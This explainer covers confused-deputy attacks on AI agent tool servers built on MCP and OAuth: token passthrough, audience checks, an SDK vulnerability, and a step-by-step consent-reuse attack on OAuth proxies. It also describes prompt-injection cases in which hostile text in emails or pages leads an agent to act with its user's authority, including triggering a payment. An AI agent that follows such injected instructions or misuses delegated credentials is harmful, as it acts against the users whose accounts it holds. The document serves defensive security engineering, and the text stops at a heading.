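# Confused deputy attacks and credential concentration in agent tool servers

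## What is a confused deputy, and why do agent tool servers become one?

A confused deputy is a program that has authority and ends up using it for someone who lacks that authority. This can happen without a break-in or a stolen password. An ordinary request is enough if the program cannot tell which of its permissions it should use for that request. Engineers ran into the problem on shared computers in the 1970s. It has returned with AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and uses other software to do it. Agents reach mail, code and company records through tool servers, which offer functions an agent can call and hold or receive the credentials needed to run them. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic published in November 2024.

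### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler named FORT sat in a system directory, SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

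The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler could write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the programmer wrote the output code before SYSX had its name, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. A rule against BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files. The output code was correct when the programmer wrote it but became wrong when the engineers granted the license. To notice this, someone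 would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

On this account, the cause is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the license. It should have used the license to write the statistics and the user's permissions to write the debugging output, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which authority to use. The operating system therefore treated the user's file name and the compiler's authority as one legitimate request.

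Tymshare's first patch was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before opening a file. That would have protected the billing records. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and programs also had kinds of authority unrelated to files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown into an expression with fourteen Boolean operators.

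Hardy became convinced that the solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The operators would give the compiler a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write to that file without looking up a name or checking permissions. A user who cannot write to BILL has no capability for it and so cannot pass one to the compiler, provided that capabilities cannot be forged.

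Semgrep, a code-security company, wants AI agents to use capabilities. Its essay *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) contrasts them with "ambient authority", a term it credits to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble. Ambient authority is permission that a program has because of what it is, regardless of what it has been asked to do. The home files license is a clear example. The holder of a capability can also pass on less access than it has, such as read access to a single folder, or pass on a forwarding reference and switch it off later.

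Hardy reported that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than comparable systems built on access lists. He was describing his own product, an operating system called KeyKOS. He also warned that systems combining capabilities with traditional permission rules sometimes suffered more from the drawbacks of both than they gained. Agents mostly work with services that already have permission rules, so the warning applies to adding capabilities to them.

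### A definition to test cases against

"Used its authority for the wrong party" is too vague to settle arguments. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gave a formal version. A privilege is a pair (o, r), an operation and a resource. A user U and a deputy D each have a set of privileges, Priv(U) and Priv(D). A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
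2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

In the compiler example, o is "write" and r is BILL. The user could not write to BILL, but the compiler could. When the user ran the compiler with BILL as the output file, the compiler wrote to it.

Read literally, the four conditions also cover cases where nothing has gone wrong. All four hold whenever the same user runs the compiler, because it writes to STAT, which the user has no right to access. They also hold for a payment gateway, which is meant to move money through a banking system that its customers cannot enter.

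Gallo therefore refines the test later in the paper by asking whether the request designated the target and whether the requester had the right to cause the action, even without being able to perform it directly. The user never named STAT, so writing to it is the compiler's own housekeeping. The gateway's customer had the right to cause the payment, but the user who named BILL had no right to cause anything to happen to it. The working test is whether a deputy applied its authority to a target that the requester picked, for an action that the requester had no right to cause.

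The paper also proves a small impossibility result, which helps to explain why the problem keeps returning. Consider three properties that a designer might want:

- The permission check looks only at whether a program possesses the right permission, and ignores which request led to its use.
- Programs may hold authority of their own alongside the authority that arrives with requests.
- No request can make a program use authority that did not come with that request.

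No system can have all three properties. If a program with both kinds of authority handles a request that needs a permission found only in the program's own store, the check finds that permission and allows the action. By assumption, the check has no information about what caused the action, so the third property fails. Gallo considers it impractical to forbid programs any authority of their own, and so concludes that the check must depend on where a request came from. In the paper's proposed scheme, each step in a chain passes on no more authority than it received.

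The paper acknowledges a gap in the scheme. Something must still decide whether an action belongs to a user's request or to the program's own housekeeping, and a manipulated program could misclassify an action. This is much the same decision that the compiler could not express, but the paper leaves it to future work.

### Agents, clients, tool servers and upstream services

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how a user's agent application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, connects to tool servers. The application creates one client for each server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments, and the application gives these lists to the language model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call with its arguments to the server, which executes it. To do so, the server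 often has to call an upstream service that holds the user's data, such as a code host, mail provider or database service.

Local tool servers run on the user's own machine, exchange messages with the application through standard input and output, and typically serve a single client. Remote servers run elsewhere, communicate over HTTP, and typically serve many clients. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine they run on, and the login procedure is only for servers reached over HTTP.

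A remote server most closely resembles the Tymshare compiler. It takes requests from many parties, it may hold credentials that those parties lack, and someone else chooses the arguments. Gallo points out that a customer number, document identifier or role name in a tool call can do what the file name did in 1977. A server repeats the compiler's mistake if it looks up whatever document number it receives using a credential that opens every document.

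There are now many of these connections. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Download counts don't measure servers or users, so they are better evidence of growth than of the number of deputies in use.

### An ordinary login

Remote tool servers that follow MCP's optional authorization rules use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. The current draft is *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026). In an MCP login, the agent's client requests access to the tool server, and an authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens.

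1. The client calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply leads the client to the right authorization server.
2. The client obtains a client identifier, a public string by which the authorization server recognises it, and registers a redirect address, the web address to which the user's browser should return afterwards. Developers can arrange this in advance, or the client can publish a web document that describes it. A third method, dynamic client registration, lets a new client register itself automatically. MCP's July 2026 revision deprecates that method but still permits it.
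3. The client generates a long random secret, the code verifier, and computes a SHA-256 hash of it, the code challenge. It then opens the user's browser at the authorization server and sends along its identifier, the challenge, the permissions it wants and the address of the tool server.
4. The authorization server logs the user in and normally shows a consent screen asking whether this client may have this access. It may skip the screen for a client that the user has approved before.
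5. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the redirect address with an authorization code, a temporary credential that should expire within ten minutes. The redirect address must match the registered one character for character, apart from the port number when the address is on the user's own machine.
6. The client sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 3. If they match, it issues an access token and sometimes a refresh token.

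The exchange of challenge and verifier is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). It exists because the authorization code travels through the browser, where it can leak. A thief who copies the code cannot redeem it without the verifier. PKCE establishes that whoever redeems the code also started the login. If an attacker starts the login and a victim's browser completes it, the attacker already has the correct verifier.

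The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to the tool server. MCP clients send it as a bearer token. Anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, which is a good reason to make it expire quickly. The refresh token lasts longer, and the client sends it only to the authorization server, which returns new access tokens in exchange without asking the user again.

An access token has a scope and an audience. The scope lists what the holder may do as named permissions, such as "files:read", and the audience is the service that should accept the token. MCP clients must name the intended tool server both when they request an authorization code and when they exchange it for a token, and the tool server must reject any token issued for another service. The client must send the name even if the authorization server does not support this feature, although the name then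 does not bind the token to that tool server.

### The second login

These steps give the client access to the tool server, but they don't give the tool server access to the upstream service. Suppose the tool server reads a user's private repositories at a code host. The host has its own authorization server and doesn't accept the client's token, so the tool server must itself become an OAuth client of that authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) treats the upstream token as separate, issued by the upstream authorization server, and forbids the tool server to pass on the token it received from its client.

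An OAuth proxy server is a tool server that serves many clients of its own but appears upstream as a single OAuth client. The upstream login takes place inside the login to the tool server, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the sequence. The agent's client sends the user's browser to the tool server with the client's identifier and redirect address. The tool server should then ask the user whether to approve this particular client. Next, it sends the browser to the upstream authorization server under its own static client identifier, which is the same for every user and every client.

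The user logs in there and approves the tool server. The tool server receives the upstream code and exchanges it for an upstream token. It then issues its own code and sends the browser back to the agent's client, which redeems that code for a token that works at the tool server.

There are now two tokens, one for calls from the client to the tool server and one for calls from the tool server to the code host. The client never handles the second, so the code host should reject any token stolen from the client. However, the code host deals only with the tool server, and its consent screen names the tool server regardless of which agent application began the login. Only the tool server can check that a call comes from a client the user approved, or that the caller is allowed to see what the call requests.

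*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveys standards and finds that OAuth handles one hop of delegation well but has no provision for chaining several. The double login is an example, because it consists of two sound one-hop grants connected by the tool server's own code, and neither authorization server inspects that connection.

An access token is somewhat like a capability, since outsiders cannot forge it and its scope can be narrow. But in a typical tool call, an argument names the repository and the token carries the authority, so naming and authority are separate again. Semgrep argues that OAuth can settle whether a user may use a server, but not whether one operation, prompted by one piece of text, should reach one resource. MCP's authorization rules do more than prove who the user is, though the essay describes them that way. Hardt and colleagues state explicitly that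 OAuth is for authorization and not for authentication, and scopes do restrict operations. Still, the authorization server sets the scope before the agent has read anything, so a token that permits reading all of a user's files does so regardless of why the agent reads them.

### Four things people call a confused deputy

Recent writing on agents applies the term "confused deputy" to at least four situations. Some fit the definition much better than others, and a fix for one may not help with another.

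The clearest case is a server or agent that uses its own account for a caller who has no right to the result. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the standard example, in which an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also handles administrative work, and it runs the query. This matches the compiler example, with the database in place of the billing file, and it meets both the four conditions and the refined test. The framework's formula requires only that the user lacks access and the agent has it, so it would also count the payment gateway as a confused deputy.

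*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a still looser definition, counting any case in which an agent acts on an unauthorised request, even if the agent has no more authority than the requester. It also gives a reason to expect this failure from language models in particular: their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction.

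MCP's own documents mostly use the term for a narrower case, an attack on OAuth proxy servers in which an attacker reuses the consent that a user gave earlier to the proxy. Here the attacker is U and the proxy is D. All four conditions hold: the attacker has no right to the victim's upstream account, the proxy can obtain access to it, the attacker triggers a login, and the proxy ends up acting on that account for the attacker. The third condition fits only loosely, because part of the attacker's request arrives through the victim's browser and looks like the victim's own, whereas the compiler could identify who had started it. The proxy mistakes one client for another, and the upstream authorization server contributes by treating the user's earlier approval of the proxy as approval of the new request.

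The third use concerns token passthrough, in which a tool server accepts a token that was never meant for it and forwards it upstream. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that this can "potentially" produce a confused deputy, because the upstream service may trust the token as though it came from the tool server, or assume that somebody has already checked it. That qualifier is justified because, if the token would have worked upstream anyway, its holder already had that authority, and the tool server adds concealment but no authority. The first condition holds only when the upstream service grants something extra because the request came through the tool server, for example by relaxing a check that it applies to strangers. There are good reasons to forbid passthrough, but most do not depend on whether it creates a confused deputy.

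The fourth use of the term is the loosest, and it is now common in research papers. An agent reads a web page, an email or a tool's output that contains hostile instructions, and follows them with its user's authority. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) calls this the classic confused-deputy position because the agent exercises the user's authority while acting on data from a less trusted party. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) uses the phrase for a server with legitimate authority that acts against the user's interest through the content it processes. That description does not require a second party who lacks a privilege.

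*Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes this more carefully from the traditional problem, in which the ambiguity is over which party the deputy serves. The agent knows who its one user is, but what that user meant is ambiguous because the agent cannot reliably tell the user's request to fetch a page from an instruction written on the page.

Whether this passes the test depends on who counts as U. If U is the user, the first condition often fails, because the user was allowed to send that email or delete that file. If U is the author of the hostile text, the first two conditions and the last hold, and the third holds provided that a sentence in a document counts as a request. That seems a fair reading, since the text does cause the action, but it is very different from typing a file name into a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts this broader reading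 and lists what changes with it: the decision-maker is now probabilistic and depends on its prompt, authority is spread over people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives as content, where an operating system would have received an explicit call.

The same paper describes a case that fits the strict definition well. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent, but the read-only limit on the original task is lost in the handoff. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The user had authorized only reading, so the task should not have been able to trigger a payment. A check that carried the read-only limit along the chain would have stopped it.

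That check would not have helped if the user had asked the agent to deal with the invoices, including payments, because the hostile message would then have asked for something the agent was already allowed to do. Gallo's scheme checks actions against what the user authorized, so it blocks an injected instruction to delete files when the user authorized only a summary, but allows an injected payment when the user authorized payments.

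## Why must a tool server not pass on the token it receives?

MCP forbids token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards the token that arrives with each client request to an upstream service. Passthrough takes the least work because it needs no second login and the server has nothing to store. It combines two faults that are easier to judge separately: the server accepts a token that an authorization server issued for another service, and it sends a client's token to an upstream service.

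The June 2025 Model Context Protocol authorization specification describes accepting tokens meant for other services and passing tokens on as two dimensions of one vulnerability, but either can occur without the other. An expense server that accepts a token meant for a file server and answers from its own database has let in a caller with the wrong token without forwarding anything. Suppose instead that the expense server rejects every token meant for another service, but attaches the ones it accepts to its own calls to a bank. Those calls fail if the bank checks the token's audience; otherwise, the bank accepts a token meant for another service. Either way, the bank has received a working token for the expense server, and anyone who finds it in the bank's logs could use it to call that server as the user.

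Token passthrough, as the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defines it, has both faults. The client obtains a token for a code host and gives it to the tool server, which forwards it without checking it. The code host accepts the token because it is the token's intended audience. The request succeeds, so a developer who tests the server sees nothing wrong.

### One token at two services

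*Securing an MCP Server on ASP.NET Core* (Kovalenko, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that connects an expense server to its AI assistant. One of the server's tools lists receipts and another approves payments. The server rejects anonymous callers but accepts a token issued for the company's file service.

Say that both services rely on the same authorization server and that a user, Maria, has logged in to both. Her two access tokens might contain these fields:

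| Field | Token for the file server | Token for the expense server |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | login.example | login.example |
| Audience (`aud`) | files.example | expenses.example |
| User (`sub`) | maria | maria |
| Scope (`scope`) | files.read | expenses.read |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:30 | 10:30 |

The authorization server signs both tokens with the same private key, and both services verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that login.example issued the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not which service should accept it.

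An attack on an expense server that checks only signature and expiry could go like this:

1. Maria's agent calls the file server at 10:05. The file server writes the whole authorization header, token included, to its log, which is one of the mistakes on Kovalenko's list.
2. An attacker who can read the log copies the token.
3. At 10:10 the attacker calls the expense server's receipt tool and attaches Maria's file token.
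4. The expense server verifies the signature, finds that the token has twenty minutes left, and reads the user field.
5. It runs the tool and returns Maria's receipts.

With an audience check, the server also compares the token's audience with its own identifier in step 4. The token's audience is files.example and the server's identifier is expenses.example, so the server replies with HTTP status 401 and an "invalid token" error, and the tool never runs. The check limits the stolen token to the file server, where the attacker can still use it until 10:30.

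A scope check might have stopped this request, since the token carries files.read and the receipt tool should require expenses.read. But different servers can use the same scope name. The sample tokens in Zuplo's *Token audience validation failed*, a troubleshooting guide from a company that sells MCP gateways, carry the scope "mcp". If two servers both required "mcp" and checked only scope, each would accept tokens issued for the other. An audience check alone isn't enough either. MCP Auth's *Bearer auth*, the documentation of a third-party library, warns that a token with the right audience may still lack permission for the operation.

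Each service also needs its own audience value. OSV's *CVE-2026-44428*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the MCP Registry, the software behind a public catalogue of tool servers. The registry checked the audience, but against the same fixed string in every deployment. A token legitimately obtained for one deployment therefore worked at all the others, where it could carry permission to publish. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.7.6.

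### Which of the specification's reasons concern security?

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives four groups of reasons for the ban. They vary a good deal in strength.

Its point about trust boundaries includes the attack on Maria's receipts. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can get into the others. This is clearly a security failure and the best reason on the list, but it is a reason to check the token's audience, and it applies equally to a server that never forwards anything. The same group includes a warning that upstream services make assumptions about who calls them and how those callers behave. Such an assumption causes a security failure only if the upstream service relaxes a check because of it.

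Banning token forwarding only indirectly helps prevent clients from evading a tool server's controls. A tool server may limit how often a client can call it, validate requests or watch traffic for abuse, but a client that holds a token for the upstream service can skip all of this by calling the service directly. Evading a limit on payments is a security failure, while evading a limit that only smooths out traffic is mostly an operational problem. In both cases, the problem begins when the client obtains an upstream token. Refusing to forward the token doesn't take it away from the client, but the ban removes the main reason for giving clients upstream tokens.

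Passing on the token weakens the audit trail, which slows the investigation of any incident. The tool server may be unable to read a token in another service's format, and then it can't tell its clients apart. The upstream service's logs may also show a request as coming from some identity other than the tool server that sent it. According to the guidance, someone with a stolen token could also use a server that doesn't check tokens as a proxy for extracting data. Besides concealing the thief, the proxy could give them access to an upstream service that accepts connections only from inside a company's network, if the tool server is inside that network.

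The fourth reason is that a server that starts as a simple relay may need security controls later, and separate tokens make them easier to add. This is sensible engineering advice, but ignoring it does not by itself make a server insecure.

Checking a token's audience is meant to prevent a direct attack, whereas the reasons not to forward a token have more to do with control and traceability. The leak described earlier, in which a server gives an upstream service a token that works on the server itself, is also a security failure, although the guidance doesn't list it.

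### How a token gets its audience

A tool server can check a token's audience only if the authorization server wrote a useful one into it. RFC 8707, an internet standard titled *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, defines the `resource` parameter, which a client uses to give the address of the tool server it wants a token for. The authorization server then puts that address in the token's audience field. Under MCP's rules, the address must include the scheme (the "https" part) and must not include a fragment (anything after a "#"). The client should give the most specific address it can, so that two tool servers on one host can have different identifiers.

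The parameter also helps against a hostile tool server. Tool servers tell clients which authorization server to use, so a hostile tool server can send a client to an honest service's authorization server. If the client asks for a token without naming a destination, it may receive one that works at the honest service and then hand it to the hostile server. When the client uses the parameter to name the hostile server's address, the authorization server can refuse the request or issue a token that the honest service will reject. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, says MCP began to require the parameter for this reason.

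Many authorization servers ignore it. Zuplo's guide collects the documented behaviour of four common ones:

| Authorization server | Audience by default | How to get a usable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra ID (version 2.0 tokens) | The client identifier of the API, whatever the client requested | Configure the tool server to expect that identifier |
| Auth0 | An API selected through Auth0's own `audience` parameter | Turn on a setting that makes Auth0 read `resource` |
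| Keycloak | Client identifiers of services, or nothing | Add a rule that writes the tool server's address into tokens |
| Amazon Cognito | Nothing | Use "resource binding", which works only for user logins |

Some of this is due to age. In *RFC 8707 implementation*, a thread on Auth0's forum, davidshen84 asked how the company would handle MCP clients that send only `resource`. According to the reply, Auth0's own parameter dates from about 2017, long before the standard one. Even with the new setting on, Auth0 follows its own parameter if a client sends both. Cognito's limit is more awkward for agents because a program that logs in as itself, with no user present, can't request resource binding. Its token therefore has no audience for a tool server to check.

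When the authorization server ignores the parameter, a tool server that follows the rules rejects legitimate users. Their tokens are genuine but contain a client identifier, or nothing, where the server expects its own address. An extra slash at the end of an address can also cause a mismatch. A developer might respond by turning off the check, and then the server accepts every token that the authorization server has signed for anyone. Zuplo recommends changing the value that the authorization server writes or, failing that, the value that the tool server expects, with a different value for each server. The specification leaves room for the second option because it allows a server to "otherwise verify" that it is the intended recipient.

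Software libraries often make it easiest to skip the audience check, which is unsafe. In FastMCP, a framework for building tool servers, a developer who leaves the audience out of the standard token verifier gets no error, and the server accepts any token from the right issuer. MCP Auth's library also makes the audience optional. According to its documentation, this is because some authorization servers don't yet support resource identifiers, and a later version will make the check mandatory.

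### The rules from 2024 to 2026

MCP's first version, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization rules, so developers of tool servers devised their own. The revision of 26 March 2025 added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, in which a tool server could itself issue its clients' tokens.

The revision of 18 June 2025 made the largest change to how tokens are handled. It classified the tool server as an OAuth resource server, a role that *Atlas survey* (2026), a set of notes for a developer training session, sums up as validating tokens that someone else has issued. Issuing them is the separate role of an authorization server, though the revision lets one operator host both on the same machine. The revision also required clients to send the `resource` parameter, required servers to check the audience, and explicitly forbade passthrough. The ban is broad, since servers must not "accept or transit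 any other tokens" than those meant for them.

The revision of 25 November 2025 dealt mainly with how clients identify themselves. It recommended the use of web documents, which the current revision, of 28 July 2026, prefers to dynamic client registration. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), which announced the July revision, lists "authorization hardening" among the main changes. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements and points out that the foundations were already in place. The July 2026 text repeats the June 2025 rules on audience checks and passthrough almost word for word.

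One of the refinements gives the client a check similar to the server's audience check. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed it to counter mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server gets a client to send it a code or token from an honest one. When the user's browser returns from a login, the response can name the authorization server that produced it. The client must now compare that name with the authorization server it meant to use. Tabata notes that this requirement applies only when the name is present, so clients have nothing to compare if the authorization server omits it.

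Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. This seems right for audience checks. A developer who followed the rules in May 2025 could have built a server that the current specification forbids, and a new revision doesn't change servers that are already running.

### CVE-2026-111771

The official software was also late to check token audiences. On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of MCP's TypeScript software development kit (SDK), the official library for building clients and servers in that language, published five security advisories. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, describes all five. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-111771 (medium severity), was that the SDK didn't check whether a token was meant for the server that received it. If a company's authorization server issued tokens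 for several services, a server built with the SDK could accept a valid token for any of them.

The flaw affects versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the original package and versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer server package. The fixes are in 1.32.0 and 2.3.0. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output are not at risk. Servers whose developers had already written an audience check are also safe, because the SDK has always let developers supply the function that verifies tokens. An earlier copy of the documentation, the Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)*, lists options in the SDK's token-checking component for the required scopes, the address of the server's metadata and the verifier function, but none for the audience. The SDK first offered a built-in audience check about sixteen months after the rule that made the check compulsory.

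Updating the package doesn't close the hole, because the new check is off by default. According to the GitHub advisory, GHSA-rvq5-wwqv-78pq, as KIberblick reports it, a developer has to make two changes together:

1. Pass a value called `expectedResource` to `requireBearerAuth()`, the function that guards incoming requests. The value is the audience that the server should require, usually its own address.
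2. Change the verifier function, `verifyAccessToken()`, so that it returns the token's audience in a field called `AuthInfo.resource`.

The SDK then compares the two as strings, ignoring a fragment and one trailing slash. A developer who makes only the first change will notice at once, because the verifier reports no audience and the server answers every request with a 401. Making only the second change is more dangerous, because the server keeps working but still accepts tokens for other services. The Model Context Protocol's *server/middleware/bearerAuth* documentation states that the SDK does not check the reported audience when `expectedResource` is unset. A developer can expose the mistake by sending the server a valid token for another service and checking for a 401. Kovalenko recommends such tests of the boundary between services over tests that only confirm that a proper login works.

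Developers who can't update yet can have the verifier reject any token whose audience doesn't include their server. Some will need to do this even after updating. The new option takes a web address, but the audience of a version 2.0 Entra token is a bare identifier, so a server behind Entra has to compare the two in its own code. Differences like this probably help to explain why the check is off by default. Requiring it immediately would have locked out users wherever the verifier reported no audience or the authorization server set an unexpected one. That is a reason for a transition period, but until the default changes, installing the update alone doesn't fix the problem.

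### If not the client's token, which one?

*MCP's Identity Crisis*, an essay from November 2025, objects, as many practitioners do, that the specification forbids a server to forward its client's token but offers no standard way to get a different one. Developers therefore fall back on fixed keys. The essay's examples are the official servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe, each of which takes a credential at startup and uses it for as long as the process runs. To serve a second user, an operator has to start a second copy of the server.

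The essay recommends "validated passthrough", in which a server checks that a token came from the company's own authorization server, that its audience is the upstream service and that it has not expired, then forwards it. It contends that API gateways from Amazon, Google and Microsoft work this way and get their security from validating tokens. It also argues that anyone who trusts a tool server with a user's confidential data should be willing to trust it with a short-lived token.

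The three examples support the argument less well than they appear to. Each sets its credential through environment settings or a command line, which follows MCP's rule for local servers. The objection is stronger for a remote server with many users, where one credential per process doesn't work.

The gateway comparison has a similar weakness. An API gateway usually belongs to the same organization as the services behind it, so a token for the service is, in effect, a token for the gateway too. A tool server that connects to Stripe may not belong to Stripe. If it accepts tokens whose audience is Stripe, anyone who obtains such a token from another program can present it there. Checking that the token is valid for Stripe doesn't show which client the user meant to authorize.

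The specification's solution is the second login, which gives the tool server its own upstream token. This also answers much of the essay's question about trust. The tool server holds an upstream token with or without the rule, so the reason for the rule can't be that servers are unfit to hold one. With a separate token, the upstream service can identify which program it has authorized and revoke only that program's access, and the client never holds a credential that would let it bypass the tool server.

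The essay anticipates this reply and objects that every server would need code for logins, callbacks, renewal and secure storage. By then the maintainers had merged a feature into the draft specification that lets a server send the user to a login page mid-task. But a scheduled job has no user to open a browser, and some company networks block both users and internal servers from reaching outside login pages. The essay proposes adding a standard field to each request for an upstream credential, alongside the token for the tool server. This is better than plain passthrough because it keeps the tool server's audience check intact. But the client would still hold upstream tokens, and the June 2025 ban on transmitting "any other tokens" rules the proposal out.

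The essay is right on the narrower point that the specification doesn't standardize how a server gets its upstream token when nobody is there to log in. OAuth's token exchange lets a server trade the token it received for one issued for the upstream service, but only if the upstream authorization server allows the exchange.

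## How does an attacker get past the consent screen of an OAuth proxy?

The second login makes token passthrough unnecessary, but combining two logins creates a new weakness. An upstream service may store a user's approval of an OAuth proxy server, and an attacker can use that earlier approval to connect a new client to the user's account. The victim only has to click a link. Audience checks don't stop the attack, because the attacker gets a genuine token for the proxy.

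### One identity for every client

A proxy would not need a static client identifier if each agent application could register itself with the upstream service, but most upstream services don't allow this. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, an account of flaws that the company's researchers found in live tool servers, reports that only 27 of 660 authorization server endpoints (4%) supported dynamic client registration. Support is rare, according to Obsidian, because open registration invites spam, phishing and denial-of-service attacks, and because most organizations don't want to disrupt a working login system.

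The operator of a tool server registers the server with the upstream service once, by hand, and receives a static client identifier such as "mcp-proxy". The tool server acts as an authorization server for its own clients and lets them register dynamically.

According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, the attack becomes possible when four conditions all hold:

- The proxy uses a static client identifier with the upstream authorization server.
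- The proxy lets clients register dynamically.
- The upstream authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval and skips its consent screen from then on.
- The proxy sends users upstream without first asking them to approve the particular client.

Only the missing consent screen is a mistake in itself. The static identifier and dynamic registration let unfamiliar clients connect, and remembering an approval saves users from approving again at every login.

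### From an honest login to the attacker's token

Suppose that Maria uses an agent application to reach a code host through a proxy that meets all four conditions. She logs in honestly:

1. Her client registers with the proxy and receives the identifier client-A. It creates a PKCE verifier, keeps it, and opens her browser at the proxy.
2. The proxy sends the browser to the code host's authorization server under the identifier mcp-proxy. Maria logs in and approves the proxy, and the authorization server sets its cookie.
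3. The proxy exchanges the upstream code for an upstream token and keeps the token.
4. Maria's client redeems the proxy's own code with the verifier and now holds a token for the proxy.

The attack can come days later:

5. The attacker registers a client with the same proxy, gives attacker.example as its redirect address, and receives the identifier client-B. The attacker creates a verifier, keeps it, and puts the matching challenge into a login link. At this point the attacker holds nothing of Maria's.
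6. Maria clicks the link in an email. It leads to the real proxy, which sends her browser to the code host's authorization server, again as mcp-proxy.
7. The authorization server finds its cookie, skips the consent screen, and sends the browser back to the proxy with a new upstream code.
8. The proxy exchanges that code for an upstream token for Maria's account. Only the proxy holds this token.
9. The proxy issues its own code for client-B and sends Maria's browser to attacker.example with the code in the address. The attacker's web server reads it there.
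10. The attacker sends the code and the verifier to the proxy and receives a token for the proxy. When the attacker calls a tool with it, the proxy calls the code host with Maria's upstream token.

The upstream authorization server follows its rules throughout. The request comes from a client it recognises and asks for permissions Maria has already granted, and the server sends the code to the proxy's registered address. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), a record of a similar flaw kept by the Dutch national cyber security centre, includes an advisory that defends this behaviour. Many providers legitimately skip the consent screen for their own applications, or for clients a user has already approved with the same scopes.

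Maria's browser also works as designed when it sends each site its own cookies and follows redirects. The redirect to attacker.example passes the usual OAuth check because the attacker registered that address for client-B. The flaw is in the proxy, which treats Maria's approval of mcp-proxy as approval of client-B.

PKCE doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker started the login and so has the client's verifier. CIRCL's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025), an advisory about a tool server that uses Microsoft's Entra ID, includes links from a sample login that show two PKCE exchanges. The link to the tool server contains the client's challenge, while the link to Entra ID contains a different challenge, created by the tool server. The attacker has the verifier for the first exchange and the tool server, acting as the proxy, has the verifier for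 the second, so both checks succeed.

### Removing one condition at a time

If each client had its own upstream identifier, client-B would be new to the code host's authorization server, so Maria would see a consent screen for client-B and could refuse. An attacker might still trick her into approving, but her old approval would no longer be enough. The proxy's operator can rarely arrange separate identifiers, because the upstream service would have to accept registrations from unfamiliar clients.

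Without dynamic registration, the attacker can't register attacker.example as a redirect address. An operator can therefore block the attack as described by registering a few known clients by hand, but this also turns away every other client. The protection also depends on the rest of the proxy. Obsidian found a server, which it doesn't name, where an attacker needed no registration. The server put the client's redirect address into a value that it sent upstream and later read back. An attacker could write a different address into that value and send the victim straight to the upstream authorization server.

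That upstream server had consent turned off for the proxy, so the victim saw no consent screen. The proxy also used token passthrough, and the token contained the victim's username and access key, so the attacker could skip the proxy and call the service behind it. The four conditions describe the usual form of the attack, but a proxy that lacks one of them may still be open to a variant.

If the upstream service asked for approval at every login, Maria would see a consent screen after clicking the attacker's link. But the screen would name mcp-proxy, which she uses and trusts, and would not mention client-B. She would probably approve, and the attack would then take two clicks instead of one.

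A consent screen at the proxy works better because it can show Maria the names client-B and attacker.example before her browser goes to the upstream service. If she refuses, any consent the upstream service has stored no longer matters. The operator can also add the screen without anyone else's cooperation. The July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol therefore require a proxy with a static identifier to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it forwards the login.

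### What the consent screen needs

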